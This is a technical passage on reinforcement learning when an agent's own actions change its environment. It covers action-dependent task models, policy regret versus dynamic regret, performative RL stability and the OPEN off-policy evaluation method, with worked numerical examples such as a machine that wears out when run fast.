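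## When the agent does influence the change

A trader who buys a hundred shares can assume that the market changes independently of their actions, but buying a million shares pushes the price up, and other traders react. Hadoux and colleagues give large stock orders as a case their semi-Markov model can't represent, because its mode transitions don't depend on the action. They leave the extension to future work. Choi and colleagues indicate that letting actions affect the mode would require replacing the Markov chain that governs the modes with an MDP.

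Other learners are a common source of such change. Khetarpal and colleagues suggest that most of the non-stationarity people experience comes from large numbers of other agents who change their behaviour for reasons that may be unknown. This change is active only if the others respond to the agent. For a self-driving car, the change is passive when other drivers take a new route because a bridge has closed. It is active if they learn that the car always brakes and start cutting in front of it.

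### Models that allow influence

When the next task depends on the agent's state and action, p(z′|s,a,z) replaces p(z′|z) in the earlier equation for the value of acting optimally. An optimal agent may therefore give up reward now to get a better task later.

If the agent can see the task, the pair (s,z) is the state of an ordinary MDP, and standard methods apply. If it can't, the problem is a mixed-observability MDP, which is a POMDP whose state has a visible part x and a hidden part y. *Learning to Trust* (2025) uses this model for an agent that receives advice of unknown reliability. It defines the transitions with two functions. T_x(x,y,a,x′) is the probability of the next visible part, and T_y(x,y,a,x′,y′) is the probability of the next hidden part given x′. Hadoux and colleagues note that their model and the hidden-mode MDP are both special cases of the mixed-observability MDP. In the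 hidden-mode MDP, T_y does not depend on x, a or x′.

As *Time-Optimal Navigation in Uncertain Environments with High-Level Specifications* (2021) points out, the agent needs a belief only about the hidden part. After each step, the new belief is proportional to

Σ_y T_y(x,y,a,x′,y′) T_x(x,y,a,x′) b(y).

For the roadworks problem with eight states and three modes, the belief covers three modes instead of 24 state-mode pairs, whether or not the change is passive. But if the agent influences the change, the model is much larger and therefore harder to learn. T_y alone has 8 × 3 × 2 × 8 × 3 = 1,152 entries, as many as the general POMDP, while the whole hidden-mode model has 393.

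In the hybrid case, the task changes both on its own and because of the agent's actions. *Off-Policy Evaluation for Action-Dependent Non-Stationary Environments* includes a simulation of air ambulances in a war zone. The rate of urgent calls rises and falls with the conflict, whatever the dispatcher does, but each ambulance becomes slower the more it flies. A model can keep some of the simplicity of the passive case by splitting the task into a part u that changes independently of the agent and a part w that the agent affects, with transition probabilities p(u′|u) and p(w′|s,a,w).

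### Delayed actions that look like outside change

If an elevator responds to commands late, a controller that ignores pending commands can mistake their effects for outside changes. One remedy in *Delays in Reinforcement Learning* is to add the pending commands to the state, which makes the problem an ordinary MDP again. With A actions and a delay of d steps, this multiplies the number of states by A^d. With four actions, a three-step delay gives 64 times as many states, and a ten-step delay gives about a million times as many. An agent can avoid this growth by ignoring the pending commands and letting its policy vary over time, but it is then adapting to changes it causes itself.

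### How dynamic regret can reward the wrong policy

Dynamic regret can fail to measure the damage an agent does to its own future tasks. In the elevator example, it did not count the harm done when the elevator was so slow that most tenants took the stairs.

Suppose a machine is in good or poor condition, and in each episode the agent runs it either fast or carefully. The condition is the task. Running fast always pays 0.2 more, but usually leaves the machine in poor condition for the next episode:

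| Action | Reward in good condition | Reward in poor condition | Chance that the next condition is poor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 1 | 0.2 | 0.9 |
| Careful | 0.8 | 0 | 0.1 |

An agent that always runs the machine fast finds it in good condition a tenth of the time and averages 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.28. One that is always careful averages 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. No other policy has a higher long-run average, because being careful costs 0.2 now and raises the expected reward in the next episode by 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64. Over 1,000 episodes, the totals are about:

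| Policy | Reward | Dynamic regret along the observed tasks | Reward lost relative to the best policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always fast | 280 | 0 | 440 |
| Always careful | 720 | 200 | 0 |

Dynamic regret ranks the two policies in the wrong order. The fast agent takes the higher-reward action in every condition it encounters, so its regret is zero even though it ruined the machine.

Guaranteeing low dynamic regret is harmful here. Every careful episode adds 0.2 to the regret, so an algorithm whose regret grows more slowly than T must run the machine fast in almost every episode, and its average reward approaches 0.28.

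The limits on change also lose their meaning. If a machine wears out only when it runs fast, the variation budget is zero for an agent that always runs it slowly and large for one that always runs it fast. The budget then depends on the policy as much as on the problem, so nobody can state it before choosing a policy.

### Policy regret

Arora, Dekel and Tewari identified this problem in bandits in *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary* (2012). Ordinary regret compares the algorithm with a competitor that plays other actions while the environment keeps reacting to the algorithm's actions. An algorithm can therefore achieve low regret by learning to "make its competitors look bad".

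They propose policy regret, which compares the agent with a fixed action played from the start, including the environment's reaction to it. If fₜ(x₁,…,xₜ) is the loss in round t after the actions x₁ to xₜ, the policy regret is

E[ Σₜ fₜ(X₁,…,Xₜ) ] − min over y of Σₜ fₜ(y,…,y),

where X₁, X₂ and so on are the agent's actions. In the machine example, always running fast has a policy regret of about 440 and always being careful has none. When past actions don't affect the losses, policy regret equals static regret. *Policy Regret in Repeated Games* (2018) gives weather prediction as a case of this kind and competition in the stock market as one where the distinction matters.

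No algorithm can keep policy regret low in every environment. Arora and colleagues prove this with an environment where an agent that starts with a certain action y loses 1 in every later round, whatever it does, and any other agent loses nothing. If an agent chooses y first with probability p, its policy regret over T rounds is about pT, but its ordinary regret is zero because all actions have the same loss in each later round.

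Learning becomes possible if the environment reacts only to the agent's last m actions. Arora and colleagues make an ordinary bandit algorithm repeat each chosen action for a batch of τ rounds, with τ larger than m. The algorithm receives only the batch's average loss, which mostly reflects how the environment reacts to that action.

The machine has a memory of one round. If the agent picks an action at random in every round, it takes both actions under the same mixture of conditions, so running fast averages 0.6 and being careful averages 0.4. If the agent instead repeats each action for ten rounds, running fast averages at most about 0.34 and being careful at least about 0.66, so the same bandit algorithm would learn to be careful.

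Batching slows learning. If the base algorithm's ordinary regret is about √T, the policy regret is about √(τT) + mT/τ. The first term comes from having fewer decisions to learn from, and the second from the rounds in which the environment is still reacting to the previous batch. Setting τ to T^(1/3) makes the total of order T^(2/3) when m is fixed. For a million rounds, the batches are then 100 rounds long and the regret is of the order of 10,000 instead of 1,000. The theorem also allows the losses to change for outside reasons, so it covers hybrid change, but it measures regret only against a single fixed action.

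*Minimax-Optimal Policy Regret in Partially Observable Markov Games* (Arora, 2026) obtains a rate of about √T in problems with hidden states and an opponent who reacts to the agent's last m policies. This requires the stronger assumptions that the opponent's responses vary smoothly with the agent's policy and that short runs of observations reveal enough about how the world works.

The algorithm keeps one policy for a whole epoch. The maximum epoch length doubles each time, but an epoch ends early if the data contradict the model behind the policy. Because the algorithm rarely switches policies, the opponent's periods of adjustment add only about mH log T to the regret. The guarantee requires the opponent's response rule to stay the same, so it covers active change but not an opponent who also changes for outside reasons.

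### Environments that respond to the deployed policy

In performative reinforcement learning, the environment depends on the deployed policy π. *On Corruption-Robustness in Performative Reinforcement Learning* (2025) models it as an MDP M(π) whose transitions and rewards both vary with π. This formulation omits the gradual change from one task to the next that p(z′|s,a,z) describes, though some later work lets the environment adjust over several deployments.

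A policy is performatively stable if it is the best policy for the environment it creates. It is performatively optimal if no other policy would earn more when each is run in the environment it creates. According to *Achieve Performatively Optimal Policy for Performative Reinforcement Learning* (2025), earlier methods found only stable policies. They deployed a policy, treated the resulting environment as fixed, found the best policy for it, and repeated.

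In the machine example, this procedure leads to the worse policy. An agent that is always careful finds the machine in good condition 90% of the time. If it treats that probability as fixed, running fast seems to give 0.2 more reward than being careful, so it switches. The machine then deteriorates, but running fast still gives 0.2 more, so the agent never switches back. Always running fast is therefore stable, even though it earns 0.28 and the optimal policy, which isn't stable, earns 0.72.

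Mandal (2026), in *Local and Global Stability in Performative Reinforcement Learning*, asks what it takes to reach stability at all. Earlier proofs required the environment to change only a little when the policy changes a little. This is hard to verify, and it can fail when other agents respond abruptly. Mandal instead lets the agent choose at random from a mixture of policies before each episode, and distinguishes two kinds of stability:

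- A mixture is globally stable if no other policy would earn more in the environments that the mixture creates.
- It is locally stable if no change of actions looks worthwhile when each state counts in proportion to how often the current policies visit it.

Mandal proves that an algorithm can approach local stability at a rate of 1/√T without assuming anything about how the environment responds. But local stability gives almost no weight to states the agent rarely reaches, even if a better policy would spend most of its time there. In one of Mandal's examples, every mixture is far from globally stable, including one that is exactly locally stable.

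To approach global stability, Mandal assumes that the transition probabilities vary by at most ε_P across policies. The algorithm's remaining gap is then at most of order γε_P/(1−γ)³, however long it runs. Mandal also proves that when the agent learns only from its own trajectories, no algorithm can guarantee a gap below the order of γε_P/(1−γ). For γ = 0.9 and ε_P = 0.01, these expressions are 9 and 0.09, on a scale where the maximum value is 10. This leaves a factor of 100 between the algorithm's guarantee and the smallest gap that might be possible.

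Even perfect global stability wouldn't rule out the bad outcome in the machine example. As Mandal explains, the comparator "does not receive its own performative effect", just as in dynamic regret. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey of predictions that change what they predict, describes a similar result by Oesterheld and colleagues. A model can usually find a prediction that comes true once made, but that prediction can still score arbitrarily badly.

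### Predicting performance when actions cause wear

If a policy might reduce its own future rewards, we would like to predict that effect from old data before deploying it. *Off-Policy Evaluation for Action-Dependent Non-Stationary Environments* illustrates the problem with a robot that earns 10 a day by running or 8 by walking. Running wears out its motors, which lowers later rewards for both running and walking. Suppose each day of running lowers them by 1%. By the 24th day of running, the robot earns less than 8 a day, and by day 48 it has earned less in total than if it had always walked. A method that treats the wear as outside change will select running every day, because running earns more than walking on any given day.

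OPEN, the paper's method, has to estimate a trend that can't be read directly from the data. If the robot mostly ran in the past, walking also became less rewarding over time, but this trend would stop if the robot started walking. OPEN uses importance sampling a second time to correct for this, so that the estimated trend reflects the effect of the policy being evaluated.

The method assumes that a policy's next performance can be predicted from its current performance and the policy that runs in between, and that this relationship never changes. The prediction can also use several past performances. For example, if performance follows a sine wave, one value doesn't show whether it is rising or falling. If the period is known, two values are enough to determine the next one exactly.

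OPEN then has to estimate the relationship from noisy data. Let Ĵᵢ be the importance-sampling estimate of the policy's performance in episode i, and suppose the true performance in each episode is θ times the one before. An ordinary regression of each estimate on the previous one gives a slope that is too small, because noise in the input hides the relationship. With performances near 10, θ = 0.99 and noise with a standard deviation of 10, the slope tends towards

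0.99 × 10² / (10² + 10²) ≈ 0.5.

The forecast would then predict that the robot's performance halves every day instead of falling by 1%. More episodes don't reduce this error, because it depends on the size of the noise.

OPEN avoids this by using an instrumental variable, a quantity that is correlated with the input but not with the noise in it. The estimate from one episode earlier, Ĵᵢ₋₁, has both properties. In the simplest case, the new slope is

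θ̂ = Σᵢ Ĵᵢ₋₁ ρᵢ Ĵᵢ₊₁ / Σᵢ Ĵᵢ₋₁ Ĵᵢ,

where ρᵢ is the importance weight that corrects for the recorded actions' effect on the next task. Each product combines estimates from different episodes, so the noise averages out and θ̂ approaches 0.99. The paper proves this convergence for linear relationships. The proof needs the average of the products in the denominator to stay away from zero, so it doesn't cover a robot whose rewards fade to nothing.

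The experiments used the robot, the air ambulances, a car whose engine weakens the faster it drives, and a diabetes simulator with purely passive change. In each, OPEN received 2,000 recorded episodes and predicted a different policy's rewards over the next 200. The paper compared these predictions with the average of 30 simulated futures and repeated each test 30 times. A method that assumes no change worked well when nothing changed, but its bias grew with the speed of change. Prognosticator, which fits a trend but assumes passive change, did better than that method, and OPEN generally did best. When change was fast, OPEN's predictions sometimes varied a lot between trials.

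OPEN also beat Prognosticator on the diabetes problem, where the correction for the agent's influence is unnecessary. Part of its advantage must therefore come from predicting each performance from earlier ones instead of fitting waves to the whole history. The paper doesn't test OPEN without the second correction, so it doesn't show how much that correction contributes. The proof also covers only a single past value, while the experiments used several hundred.

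OPEN gives a single prediction without a confidence interval, and the paper warns that using it as it stands in safety-critical settings would be irresponsible.

### Testing whether change is passive

The paper on OPEN expresses passivity as a condition that has to hold for any policies π_a and π_b:

Pr( Jᵢ₊₁(π) | Jᵢ(π); π_a ) = Pr( Jᵢ₊₁(π) | Jᵢ(π); π_b ),

where Jᵢ(π) is the performance of π in episode i, and the policy after the semicolon is the one that actually ran in that episode. This suggests an experiment:

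1. Toss a coin to decide whether the agent uses policy A or policy B in an episode.
2. In the next episode, use the same measuring policy in either case and record the rewards and transitions.
3. Repeat many times and compare the episodes that followed A with those that followed B.

The coin matters because, in ordinary records, a policy can be correlated with a change it didn't cause. If a building's manager switches to a faster elevator controller whenever traffic is heavy, heavy traffic will tend to follow the faster controller even if the controller has no effect on it. Using the same measuring policy also matters, since two policies can earn different rewards in the same task.

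For the machine in good or poor condition, a few dozen episodes would be enough to detect the agent's influence, because poor condition follows fast running 90% of the time and careful running 10% of the time. Smaller effects take far longer to detect. Suppose a day of slow elevator service reduces the next day's calls by 1%, and the number of calls normally varies by 10% from day to day. A standard test with a 5% false-alarm rate needs about 1,570 days with each controller to have an 80% chance of detecting the effect. Testing two controllers would therefore take more than eight years, even without separate days for measurement.

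The test can also miss a large effect that builds up slowly. If the robot tosses a coin every day for a year to decide whether to run or walk, its rewards fall by about 84%. But its rewards on days after running and days after walking differ by only about 1% on average, because the same worn-out robot earns both. Running or walking for 30 days at a time makes the cause clearer, because rewards fall by 26% over a block of running and don't fall over a block of walking. However, a year has only 12 such blocks to compare. With many identical robots, half could run and half could walk for the whole year.

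Some effects cannot be detected until it is too late. The paper on OPEN gives the example of a motor that degrades without any loss of performance and then breaks down. A test that ends before the breakdown would show no difference between the policies, and OPEN would have no trend to extrapolate.

A negative result also applies only to the policies tested. A trader who sees no market reaction to orders of a hundred shares has little evidence about what an order for a million would do.
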